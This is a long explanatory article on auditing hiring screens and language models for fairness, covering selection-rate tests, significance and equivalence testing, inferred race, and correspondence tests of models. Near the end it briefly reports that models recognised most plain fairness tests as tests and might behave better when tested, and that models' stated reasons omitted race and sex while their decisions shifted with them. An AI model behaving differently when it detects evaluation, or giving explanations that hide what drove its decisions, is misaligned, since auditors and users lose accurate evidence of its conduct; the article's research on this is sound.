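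A rejected applicant from group B can still object that the screen selects 50% of one group and 32% of the other. The auditor's answer rests on the moral premise that this employer is responsible for judging applicants accurately, but not for their earlier schooling. Someone who follows Rawls may reject that premise, and the work test can't prove them wrong. The auditor should therefore publish the selection rates beside the main result, which New York's law would require anyway.

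The auditor may also want to know whether the screen applies different criteria to the two groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* proposes training a second model to guess each applicant's group from how much each feature raised or lowered their score. The paper counts guesses that beat chance as unequal treatment. In this example, the guesses would probably beat chance even if the screen used one formula for everybody, because the groups differ so much in their qualifications. The result would be more useful for finding features to question than for deciding whether the screen passes or fails.

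Different facts would lead to a different choice:

| What the auditor finds | What changes |
|---|---|
| The work test reveals 100 more suitable people in group B, and the screen selects only 20 of them | The definition stays the same, but the screen fails it, with rates of 80% and 60% |
| The employer refuses to test anyone, and supervisors' ratings are the only record | Conditional demographic parity, using only job requirements that the employer can justify |
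| The employer trains every recruit from scratch, so present skill hardly matters | Demographic parity |
| Unsuitable recruits give up other jobs and soon lose this one | Equalized odds, because wrongful selection now harms applicants too |
| The recruiter can see only 100 people | A comparison of the last people selected and the first people rejected in each group |

Few employers will pay for a work test, so many auditors will have to use conditional demographic parity. Most of the argument will then be about which job requirements are legitimate.

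## Choosing the groups, the data and the threshold

An auditor who has chosen a definition still has to decide which decisions to count together, how to sort people into groups, and how large a gap matters. Any of these choices can reverse the verdict. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, using records of 4.2 million real job applications. The hiring software passed the four-fifths rule when they pooled the applications, but when they examined each position separately, 17.6% of the positions they tested showed adverse impact against Black applicants, or 10.6% after correcting for the number of tests.

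### The same records, pooled and separated

The software came from pymetrics, whose clients asked applicants to play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a client, pymetrics compared the game results of at least 50 current employees with those of random people in its database. Applicants who scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 got a "recommend". The rest, about 42% of applications, had little chance of reaching a human recruiter. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

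Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. An earlier analysis published by the company's own researchers also reported only pooled figures, and it found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment law.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, explains the problem with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, the two patterns could cancel out completely:

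| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.67, against group A |
| Finance job | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.67, against group B |
| Both together | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

Pooling can also create a gap that no employer caused. Suppose the warehouse selects 60% of applicants from each group and the finance firm selects 20%. If 800 of group A's 1,000 applications go to the warehouse and 800 of group B's 1,000 go to the finance firm, the pooled rates are 52% and 28%, a ratio of 0.54.

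Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the four-fifths rule job by job, as the US federal guidelines behind it do. (The EEOC has since approved a final rule rescinding those guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026).) They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would usually produce. For Black applicants, they could test 772 positions after excluding any where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. Of these, 136 met both conditions, which gives the 17.6%.

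With so many tests, some positions will meet the conditions by luck. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 39 of the 772 positions would show a significant gap even if the software treated everyone alike. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit these false alarms. The auditor first calculates each test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if only chance were at work. The auditor then ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank × 0.05 / 772. That result and all those ranked before it count as significant. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5% or less. After the correction, 82 positions, or 10.6%, remained.

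The corrected figure is the better estimate of how widespread the problem was across the vendor's clients. But an investigator looking into one position at one employer has run only one test rather than 772, so the uncorrected result may be the relevant one. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point about how the EEOC might choose its cases.

The figures also depend on whether positions, applications or applicants are counted. The 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Stanford HAI gives 26% as the share of applicants, but the paper gives it as the share of applications. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, and 18.5% of Asian applicants applied to at least one of those positions. If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants in the affected positions at the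 same rate as the group with the highest rate, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

Even grouping positions by occupation hid most of this adverse impact. In computer and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, although 16.7% of the positions showed adverse impact after correction. The only exception was architecture and engineering, which had an overall ratio of 0.65 for Black applicants but just eight positions to test.

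The findings are more striking because pymetrics tried to remove such disparities from each model before selling it. The models may have passed on the people used to test them but failed on the people who later applied, though the study doesn't establish the cause. It also doesn't show that any employer broke the law. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job and could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. They recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position, and note that New York City's worked example for its bias audits seems to combine positions and even employers.

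An audit of positions can still miss what happens to one person across many employers. Of the applicants who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% got no recommendation. That was only about 20 people, but Bommasani and colleagues found more complete rejection than chance would produce at every number of applications they examined. They compared this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, where about as many applicants were rejected everywhere as independent decisions would produce. The results probably differed because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so different models judged the same person on the same data. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions before the chance of complete rejection fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 under independent decisions. Comparing groups would not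 reveal this problem, because the people rejected everywhere need not share a race or sex.

### A large gap and a certain gap

Suppose a small employer selects 10 of 20 applicants from group A and 7 of 20 from group B, and a large employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 and 4,500 of 10,000. The ratios are 0.70 and 0.90, so only the small employer fails the four-fifths rule. The significance test in the pymetrics study gives the opposite answer. It divides the gap in selection rates by the typical size of a chance gap:

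z = (rate A − rate B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here p is the selection rate for both groups together, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants in each group. The small employer's z is 0.15 / 0.156 = 0.96, and the large employer's is 0.05 / 0.0071 = 7.1. By convention, a gap is significant if z is at least 1.96, because chance alone produces a gap that large, in either direction, about 5% of the time. Chance would produce a gap as large as the small employer's about a third of the time, and one as large as the large employer's less than once in a billion times.

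The small employer has too little data to show whether its process is unequal. At the same selection rates, it would need about 84 applicants from each group before the gap became statistically significant. The large employer's gap is almost certainly real, but an auditor can't tell from significance whether a five-point gap is acceptable, because any gap, however small, becomes significant with enough applicants.

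Bommasani and colleagues required both a low ratio and a statistically significant gap for a finding of adverse impact. This avoids accusing an employer because of a trivial difference or a sample of only three applicants. But "no adverse impact" can then mean either that the gap was too small or that there was too little data, and a reader who sees only that phrase can't tell which.

### Who has to prove what

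A significance test presumes that there is no gap until the data show otherwise, so an employer with little data usually passes. An employer that collects race from few applicants is therefore less likely to fail. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, want to reverse the burden of proof with an equivalence test, a method that drug regulators use to check that two medicines have the same effect. The auditor first sets a tolerance band, such as ratios between 0.8 and 1.25, and presumes that the true ratio lies outside it. The auditor then calculates a 90% confidence interval, a range of values for the true ratio that are reasonably compatible with the data. There are three possible verdicts:

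- **Pass:** the whole interval is inside the band.
- **Fail:** the whole interval is outside the band.
- **Insufficient information:** the interval crosses an edge of the band.

The table shows the results of the tests for the two employers and for the hiring screen, which selected 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 320 of 1,000 from group B.

| | Small employer | Large employer | Hiring screen |
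|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| z | 0.96 | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| Four-fifths rule alone | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Significance alone | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Fail only if both fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 90% interval for the ratio | 0.38 to 1.30 | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.58 to 0.70 |
| Equivalence test | Insufficient information | Pass | Fail |

The equivalence test is the only one that separates all three cases, but small employers may never pass it. Even an employer that selected exactly half of each group would need about 109 applicants per group for the interval to fit inside the band. "Insufficient information" still describes a small employer's position more accurately than a pass does.

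Which presumption is right depends on what the verdict is for. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also uses a tolerance band but presumes that the gap lies inside it, so the small employer would still be presumed fair. Tang and colleagues provide one test for certifying a violation, which guards mainly against false accusations, and another for early warning, which guards mainly against missed violations. A regulator about to impose a fine has reason to use the first, and a company checking its own system before launch should prefer the second. A vendor that wants to advertise its screen as fair should have to pass an equivalence test, because a lack of proof that the screen is unfair does not show that it is fair.

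All these tests depend on estimating chance variation correctly, which the usual formulas can fail to do. Huang and Hooker studied prices from car insurers, whose software always quotes the same price for the same customer profile. The usual regression formulas assume some randomness in each price. When they used formulas suited to fixed outputs instead, the estimated uncertainty changed by a factor of up to 2.6, in either direction. They then tested 34 Illinois insurers for proxy discrimination, in which a factor such as location stands in for race. They flagged none with the standard formula and 16 with the corrected one. The data covered one standard driver profile and the racial make-up of postal areas, so the result is stronger evidence about the formula than about any insurer.

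Pass-fail verdicts are also less reliable when a result is close to the tolerance. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compared audits of the same models run under different numerical settings, which can slightly change a model's output. Of 60 verdicts with a tolerance of five percentage points, 17 had a confidence interval that included the tolerance. Six of those 17 changed with the settings, and none of the other 43 did. Auditors can therefore reveal most of the doubtful verdicts by publishing the interval.

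### Differences, ratios and the cut-off

The choice between a difference and a ratio matters most when an employer selects very few or very many people. Suppose two groups' test scores have the same bell-shaped spread, but group B's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. The employer can set the cut-off wherever it likes:

| Cut-off | Group A selected | Group B selected | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
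| Strict | 10% | 5.7% | 4.3 points | 0.57 |
| Middle | 50% | 38.2% | 11.8 points | 0.76 |
| Lenient | 90% | 83.7% | 6.3 points | 0.93 |

The strict cut-off has the smallest difference but the worst ratio. An auditor who allows a difference of up to five points would pass only the strict cut-off, while one using the four-fifths rule would pass only the lenient one. Both measures are valid. The ratio describes an individual applicant's relative chances, and the difference shows how many people per hundred applicants the gap affects. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses both kinds of measure.

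The table also shows why an auditor needs to know how the employer uses the scores. The pymetrics study used the company's standard cut-off of 0.5, but some clients split the recommended applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend", or sorted everyone into five tiers. An employer that interviewed only the top tier would have applied a stricter cut-off than the study did, and its ratios could have been lower.

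The verdict can also depend on the tolerance. The large employer's ratio of 0.90 passes the equivalence test. With a tolerance of five percentage points instead, the verdict would be "insufficient information" even with 20,000 applicants, because the 90% interval for the difference runs from 3.8 to 6.2 points. Huang and Hooker require auditors to fix the tolerance, the groups and the test before they see the results, so that they can't choose whichever combination gives the answer their client wants.

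### Which groups to compare

Sorting people by one attribute at a time can hide a disadvantage that affects only people with a combination of attributes, such as Black women. In the pymetrics data, 1.8% of the positions tested showed adverse impact against women. For Black women the figure was 8.5%, and 50.8% of them had applied to at least one position with adverse impact against their group.

But finer groups also change the calculation. Black women's overall selection rate was 53.0%, slightly higher than the 52.5% for all Black applicants, yet their impact ratio was lower, at 0.80 instead of 0.84. (Both ratios are averages across positions, so they differ from the pooled 0.90.) One likely reason is that an impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, and this top rate tends to rise as an auditor creates more groups.

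When an auditor compares each group with the one selected most often, a fair screen can fail in small samples. Suppose a screen selects each applicant by coin toss, and the auditor divides the applicants into 14 groups of 50 (New York's law has 14 combined categories). By chance, the highest selection rate will typically be about 62%. A group then needs a rate of nearly 50% to reach four-fifths of that, and on average about six of the 14 will fall short. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* instead compares against a privileged group named in advance, so luck doesn't affect the choice of comparison group, though an auditor who names the wrong group may miss favouritism towards another.

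Some groups are too small for any result to be convincing evidence of a disadvantage. If a screen selects half of all applicants and rejects all four members of a group, that would happen by chance one time in 16, or about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit. If the screen selects only one applicant in ten, a group needs at least 29 members before rejecting all of them counts as evidence. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates limits of this kind for different group sizes and selection rates. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* recommends different tests for large and small groups, because a fixed threshold produces false alarms in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones.

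Counting records instead of people can make a group look bigger than it is. One comparison in *Same Model, Different People* uses 31 hospital visits by patients of one race who were later readmitted, and those visits came from only 24 patients. Repeated visits by the same person carry less information than visits by different people, so an auditor who treats them as independent will overstate how certain the result is.

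The categories may not suit the people in the data. Applicants to pymetrics positions chose from US racial categories, but only about a third of those who gave their country lived in the United States, and many others lived in India. Nearly everyone in Mumbai would count as "Asian", so an auditor there might learn more by comparing castes or religions. Published audits already cover a narrow range of groups, and using one country's categories elsewhere keeps that range narrow.

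### When the auditor does not know people's race

Nearly 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no race recorded. Some employers chose not to let the company collect it, and some applicants may have declined to answer. Bommasani and colleagues did not try to infer the missing data, partly because they had no applicant names. They think their results understate the total adverse impact, since they counted neither the affected applicants who didn't give their race nor the positions with too few answers to test. That is reasonable for the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because the positions they could test may differ from those they couldn't.

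Self-reported race is usually the best information available. But if applicants who expect discrimination don't report their race, and the software does score them lower, the gap measured among those who report it will be smaller than the gap among all applicants.

The alternative is to infer race from names, addresses or both. This fills the gaps but puts some people in the wrong group, which usually makes two groups look more alike. In the hiring example, the true selection rates are 50% and 32%. Suppose the auditor guesses each applicant's group and is right three times in four. The 1,000 people labelled group A are then 750 from A and 250 from B, and the reverse holds for the people labelled group B:

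- **Labelled group A:** 750 × 50% + 250 × 32% = 455 selected, or 45.5%.
- **Labelled group B:** 750 × 32% + 250 × 50% = 365 selected, or 36.5%.

The ratio rises from 0.64 to 0.80, which narrowly passes the screen. If nine in ten guesses were right, the ratio would be 0.70, which would fail.

This calculation assumes that the mistakes are unrelated to the decisions, which may not be true. An address, for example, identifies Black applicants most reliably in neighbourhoods where nearly everyone is Black. If a screen also penalises those neighbourhoods, the people the auditor labels as Black will have been treated worse than Black applicants in general, and the measured gap could be too large. Huang and Hooker warn that using inferred race biases the estimated gap, so a larger sample doesn't solve the problem. Auditors who infer race should test the method on people whose race they know and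 publish its accuracy for each group. New York forbids inferring race in its bias audits.

Privacy is another reason data are missing, since companies may hesitate to give outsiders a file of people's race and job applications. Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, propose that the auditor turn the real file into a fake one as soon as it arrives, then delete the original. The method counts how many people have each combination of characteristics, adds random noise to the counts, and creates artificial records to match. The noise limits what anyone could learn about a particular person from the fake records. Yuan and Wang tested the method on three standard datasets and concluded that it allows meaningful fairness evaluations.

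The noise distorts the counts of small groups most. In their illustration, the count of white women rises from 33 to 35, a 6% change, while the count of Black men falls from 13 to 10, a 23% change. The numbers therefore become least reliable for the people an intersectional audit is meant to protect. The company must still hand over the real data once, and the method can't supply race data that nobody recorded.

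### Why a threshold does not transfer

The four-fifths rule uses one number for every employer and every group of applicants. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, tested what happens when auditors apply a threshold from one population to another. They simulated cities of 800 residents and made the decisions fair in some and unfair in others, because nobody knows for certain which real systems are fair.

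Their measure compares pairs of people with similar qualifications. A pair counts against the system if the person whose area has more members of the protected group gets the worse outcome. A fair system also produces some of these pairs by chance, so its score is above zero by an amount that depends on the city. Outcomes can cluster for reasons other than unfairness, such as a weak local job market, and in some cities the cluster happens to overlap with the neighbourhoods where the protected group lives.

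The researchers set a threshold that only 5% of fair cities without such clusters would exceed. When they applied it to fair cities with clusters, it wrongly flagged 21.0% of them. Two of their cities show how the threshold can fail in both directions:

| | City A (fair) | City B (unfair) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Borrowed threshold | 0.0441 | 0.0441 |
| Verdict with borrowed threshold | Unfair | Fair |
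| Typical score if the city were fair | 0.0455 | 0.0363 |
| City's own threshold | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |
| Verdict with own threshold | Fair | Unfair |

To find a city's own threshold, the auditor models what fair decisions would look like there, uses the model to generate 499 sets of outcomes, and checks which scores would be unusual among them. This cut the false alarm rate from 21.0% to 6.2%. Collecting more data does not remove the need for this, because the borrowed threshold still flagged 17.8% of fair cities when each had 1,600 residents.

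However, the improved audit detected only 43.8% of the unfair cities when the auditor knew exactly where the protected group lived, and only 22.4% when the auditor had to estimate this from individual records, as a real auditor would. Passing such an audit is therefore weak evidence that a system is fair.

The method also requires someone to decide how much local variation a fair system may show, which is a moral decision that the data can't settle. Allowing finer variation reduced detection from 46.6% to 14.6% in one set of simulations, so a regulator that allows it will let many unfair systems through. Jafta and colleagues want the regulator to decide before anyone sees the outcomes, with advice from people who know the area and from those affected.

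These simulations tested a specialised measure, so their error rates won't carry over to impact ratios in hiring, but the general problem also applies there, as the coin-tossing screen with 14 groups showed. A ratio of 0.78 might be unremarkable for one employer and strong evidence of a disadvantage at another. Auditors can adapt the remedy by shuffling the group labels in the employer's own records thousands of times, which removes any link between group and selection, and counting how often a ratio that low appears. This accounts for group sizes and for the choice of the best-performing group as the comparison, but not for legitimate differences between applicants.

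### Parts that pass and a whole that fails

Many employers assemble their hiring screen from several suppliers' software, rather than using a single program as in the example so far. A parser extracts facts from résumés, another program ranks the applicants, and the employer sets the cut-off. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that each part can appear compliant while the combination discriminates.

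The simplest way this can happen is multiplication. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and each stage has an impact ratio of 0.9:

| Stage | Group A remaining | Group B remaining | Ratio at this stage | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser accepts the résumé | 800 | 720 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ranking program shortlists | 400 | 324 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Employer's cut-off | 100 | 73 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

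Three suppliers could each publish a ratio well above 0.8, and the employer would still fail the four-fifths rule. The stages can also interact. A vendor may test its ranking program at a lenient cut-off and report a ratio of 0.93, while the employer uses the strict cut-off from the earlier example, which gives a ratio of 0.57 for the same scores. Or a parser may ignore race and sex but fail to recognise some foreign qualifications, so the ranking program never receives that information, even if it treats identical records identically.

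The parts of a system may also follow different fairness definitions. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe a parser that does not use protected attributes, a ranking program built for demographic parity, and an employer's cut-off chosen to meet the four-fifths rule. No one has checked whether the complete system meets any of these three definitions.

Finding the cause of a disparity is harder than finding the disparity, because the employer, though legally responsible, usually can't inspect the vendors' software, and the vendors often don't know how the employer has configured it. Even if they identify the faulty part, the company that must fix the problem may not control that part. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend testing the parts both separately and together, recording the software version and cut-off behind each decision, and settling in the contract who will repair what. They base their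 argument on published research and their reading of the regulations, not on an experiment, so it shows how such failures can arise but not how common they are.

An auditor can at least detect a combined failure without the vendors' help. The employer's records show how many people in each group applied and how many reached a recruiter, which is enough to calculate the ratio between the groups' selection rates for the whole chain. If the employer also records who remained after each stage, the auditor can see where the groups' rates diverge. A good final ratio could still hide a stage that wrongly rejects members of group B, if a later stage favours that group. The applicants rejected earlier would not benefit from the later advantage.

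## Auditing language models for fairness

An employer can replace the whole hiring screen with a language model by giving it a job description and a résumé and asking whether to interview the applicant. The same model may also help a rejected applicant write a complaint, explain a lease to a tenant and make up a bedtime story. An auditor can apply the earlier definitions to the hiring task, but the other tasks usually lack what most group definitions need:

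- **A decision.** Demographic parity compares selection rates, and a bedtime story selects nobody.
- **A correct outcome.** Equalized odds and predictive parity need a record of who was suitable. No record shows what the right complaint letter would have been.
- **A fixed population.** The hiring screen's selection rates of 50% and 32% describe 2,000 applicants to one employer. A chatbot's users live in many countries and ask about anything, and outsiders seldom know who they are.

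Auditors of language models have therefore mostly asked a different question: does the answer change when only the person's apparent group changes?

### Whether a general-purpose model can be fair

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can make a general-purpose large language model (LLM) fair in the sense these definitions intend. Hiding the protected attribute fails because text, unlike a table, has no column to delete. In the paper's example, Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. If a developer deletes "Portugal" to hide her national origin, the reader can no longer work out that she probably went to Brazil. Models can also guess people's age, sex and location from their Reddit profiles, so deleting explicit mentions wouldn't be enough.

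Group definitions are hard to satisfy when users and tasks vary so much. Lechner and colleagues had shown that no useful model can be fair for every population it might be applied to, and people apply a general-purpose model to many populations. Individual fairness would need a separate measure of similarity for each task, and counterfactual fairness would need a separate causal model. Tasks also differ in whether the model should use sensitive attributes. A lender shouldn't consider an applicant's sex, but a doctor asking about a drug may need to mention that the patient is pregnant, so removing every sensitive attribute from the model would make it useless to the doctor.

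Some definitions of fairness no longer have anything to measure when the system is a language model. For example, a search engine can divide its visitors fairly among websites about coffee, but a chatbot that explains how to roast coffee beans may draw on all those websites without sending visitors to any of them.

Anthis and colleagues titled their paper "The Impossibility of Fair LLMs", but they acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically, so the paper offers no theorem like Chouldechova's. They also acknowledge that a new framework might avoid the problems. They overstate an earlier result when they write that several group definitions of fairness can't hold together even approximately. Bell and colleagues found many ways to nearly satisfy such definitions together when groups have similar base rates.

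The argument is convincing against a certificate that declares a model fair for every purpose, but much weaker against a test of one use. Once an employer has fixed the job, the instructions and the pool of applicants, the model makes decisions about a known population, and the employer may later learn who did well. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend tests for particular contexts. They also want developers to share data on what people ask and how models respond, which would help auditors decide which contexts to test. If they are right, a good result in hiring is little reason to expect a good result in lending.

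### How a correspondence test of a model works

For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used a public records request to get real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They kept the 801 applicants who had both a résumé and a recorded interview, and then followed these steps:

1. **Set the task.** They gave the model the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, and asked for a hiring score from 1 to 5.
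2. **Remove the old signals.** They took out names, pronouns, titles and colleges, along with details such as a mention of a husband or wife.
3. **Add new signals.** They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Each version got matching pronouns and one of 20 names that strongly signal its group. To keep the college from acting as a signal, they picked one of three similar Texas universities at random.
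4. **Check the signals.** They asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex. The answers usually matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.
5. **Score each version separately,** with the same instructions.
6. **Compare versions of the same application.** The qualifications are identical, so an average gap between groups must come from the signals.

The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The models generally scored women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. On GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the pattern persisted when they reworded the instructions, added federal anti-discrimination guidance, left out the interview or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia.

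If the model answers only yes or no, the auditor counts the pairs in which the answers differ. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants for real job postings. In 953 pairs, GPT-3.5 accepted only the applicant with a distinctively white name, and in 443 it accepted only the one with a distinctively Black name. The gap in acceptance rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points.

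Auditors also have to allow for models that give different answers to the same request. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe a mistake in their earlier draft. They had compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores of six groups with the gap between two runs of an identical request. The first gap was about 2.4 times the second, which they took for a substantial disparity. But six random scores spread more widely on average than two, so a model with no bias would produce a ratio of about 2.25. The gap between the six groups should instead be compared with the gap between the highest and lowest scores of six identical runs. Using corrected methods on 7,909 decisions by four models, they still found a small effect in hiring, with white men's names scoring lowest.

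Auditors also have to put each name on the same applications. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) reworded their instructions, and the new wording seemed to hurt Black applicants. They then noticed that this part of the test had put Black names on weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96 out of 5, while the ones with white names averaged 3.39. The effect disappeared when they compared the same applications.

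A correspondence test can't replace a comparison of selection rates. Gaebler and colleagues also used GPT-3.5's scores to calculate impact ratios for the original applicants. When only a score of 5 counted as selection, Black and Hispanic applicants were selected at higher rates than white applicants. With a cut-off of 4, white applicants had the higher rate, and with a cut-off of 3 the rates were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise. Unlike a correspondence test, these ratios can't separate bias in the model from real differences between applicants.

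But the correspondence test misses disparities that don't depend on the signals it changes. Software that deletes names before scoring would pass automatically, like the credit model that Verma and Rubin retrained without gender. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signals, the impact ratios hardly changed, and race and sex could still be predicted quite accurately from the remaining text. An auditor of an employer's system should therefore run both tests.

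### Why the studies disagree

Researchers using these methods have found gaps in both directions. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) reports a strong preference for white names. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports preferences for Black and female applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear preference. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that models estimated higher salaries for men.

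| Study | Models | Material | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 built on Mistral 7B | 554 résumés, 571 job descriptions | White names favoured in 85.1% of tests | Women's names favoured in 11.1% of tests |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 8, available in early 2024 | 801 real applications | Moderately higher scores for minorities | Moderately higher scores for women |
| Karvonen and Marks | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models | 111 résumés in the main hiring test | Up to 12 points in favour of Black applicants | Same direction, generally smaller |
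| Gao and colleagues | 14, released from May 2023 to April 2026 | 24,024 pairs for race, 48,048 for sex | From 2.1 points for white names to 3.0 for Black names | From 1.9 points for men to 5.8 for women |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B | 40,726 requests | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| Keita and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral | 2,484 résumés in 12 versions each | Varies by model | Salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men |

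The age of the model explains some of this. In Gao and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 was the only model that significantly favoured white names or men. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap for race or sex. The researchers suggest that developers first overcorrected the old bias in training and then moved towards neutrality.

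That is plausible, but GPT-3.5 was their only model from 2023, and other researchers got different results with it. It favoured women and minorities in Gaebler and colleagues' tests. VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, which summarises a study of résumé scoring, reports that GPT-3.5 scored women about 0.45 points higher than otherwise identical men. The studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but they also gave it different material and asked different questions.

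**Names.** Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. Their simulated employer selected the résumés whose numbers were closest to those of the job description. They found a significant preference for white names in 85.1% of tests, but this figure doesn't show how large the preference was. To reflect the US population, they chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names. Changing how they matched names by frequency could switch which group's names were favoured in most tests, so part of the gap may come from how often a name appears in training text.

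Karvonen and Marks first gave models simple prompts (instructions from a user or company) that told them not to discriminate, and found gaps close to zero between groups of applicants. They then kept the instruction not to discriminate but added realistic details, including a company's name, location and description of its culture. With details from Meta's careers page, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model went from favouring Black applicants by 2 percentage points to 11. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

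Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the instructions limited acceptance to the top 10% of candidates. The models' written reasons did not help detect the gap. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent group, and none of the explanations mentioned race or sex.

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* reports that models choosing between two CVs consistently preferred the candidate with a female name, across 70 professions. When the models rated each CV alone, women's advantage was negligible. A forced choice between equally qualified candidates can turn a very slight preference into a consistent one.

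Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, and their models tied every set of identical applications. To get an informative ranking, they varied the quality of the applications and balanced it across racial groups. They found no clear racial gap in these rankings either. A candidate's position in the list affected their rank at least as much as membership in any racial group. The candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place, so auditors should shuffle the list.

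The disguise also made the test harder to recognise. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what a request was for, the models described 89% of the rankings with identical applications as fairness or bias tests, but only 2% of the disguised ones. This should worry auditors because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. However, this experiment can't show whether recognition changed any decisions.

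A model can favour women in one answer and men in another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave models from 2023 and 2024 résumés that differed only in name or pronouns. The models were 14% more likely to hire women than men, but most offered women lower pay. An audit of hiring decisions alone would have missed the pay gap.

The salary gap that Keita and colleagues reported is harder to interpret, because they changed the wording of the résumés as well as the names. They described men with adjectives such as "decisive" and women with ones such as "empathetic". When they separated the two influences on 300 résumés, names, titles and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap in the cases where these had a detectable effect, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. Men's and women's real résumés may also differ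 in this way, but the difference in wording makes the full gap a poor measure of how a model treats two people with identical applications.

For 2026 models, the best evidence points to small gaps in simple tests. Vohra and Ravikiran found that Black names scored 0.047 points higher than white names on the five-point hiring scale, but were shortlisted 0.2 percentage points less often. Neither difference was significant after correction. They also planted disparities in the medical rankings to check how small a gap the test could detect. The test measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less.

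This evidence doesn't establish how the same models behave in a real company. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts and only 12 basic applications each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and they switched off the models' reasoning where they could. Karvonen and Marks found their largest gaps after adding the kind of detail these prompts leave out, but they tested models from 2025 and earlier. An employer's auditor should use the employer's own prompt, job descriptions and cut-off, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

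### When the right answer depends on the group

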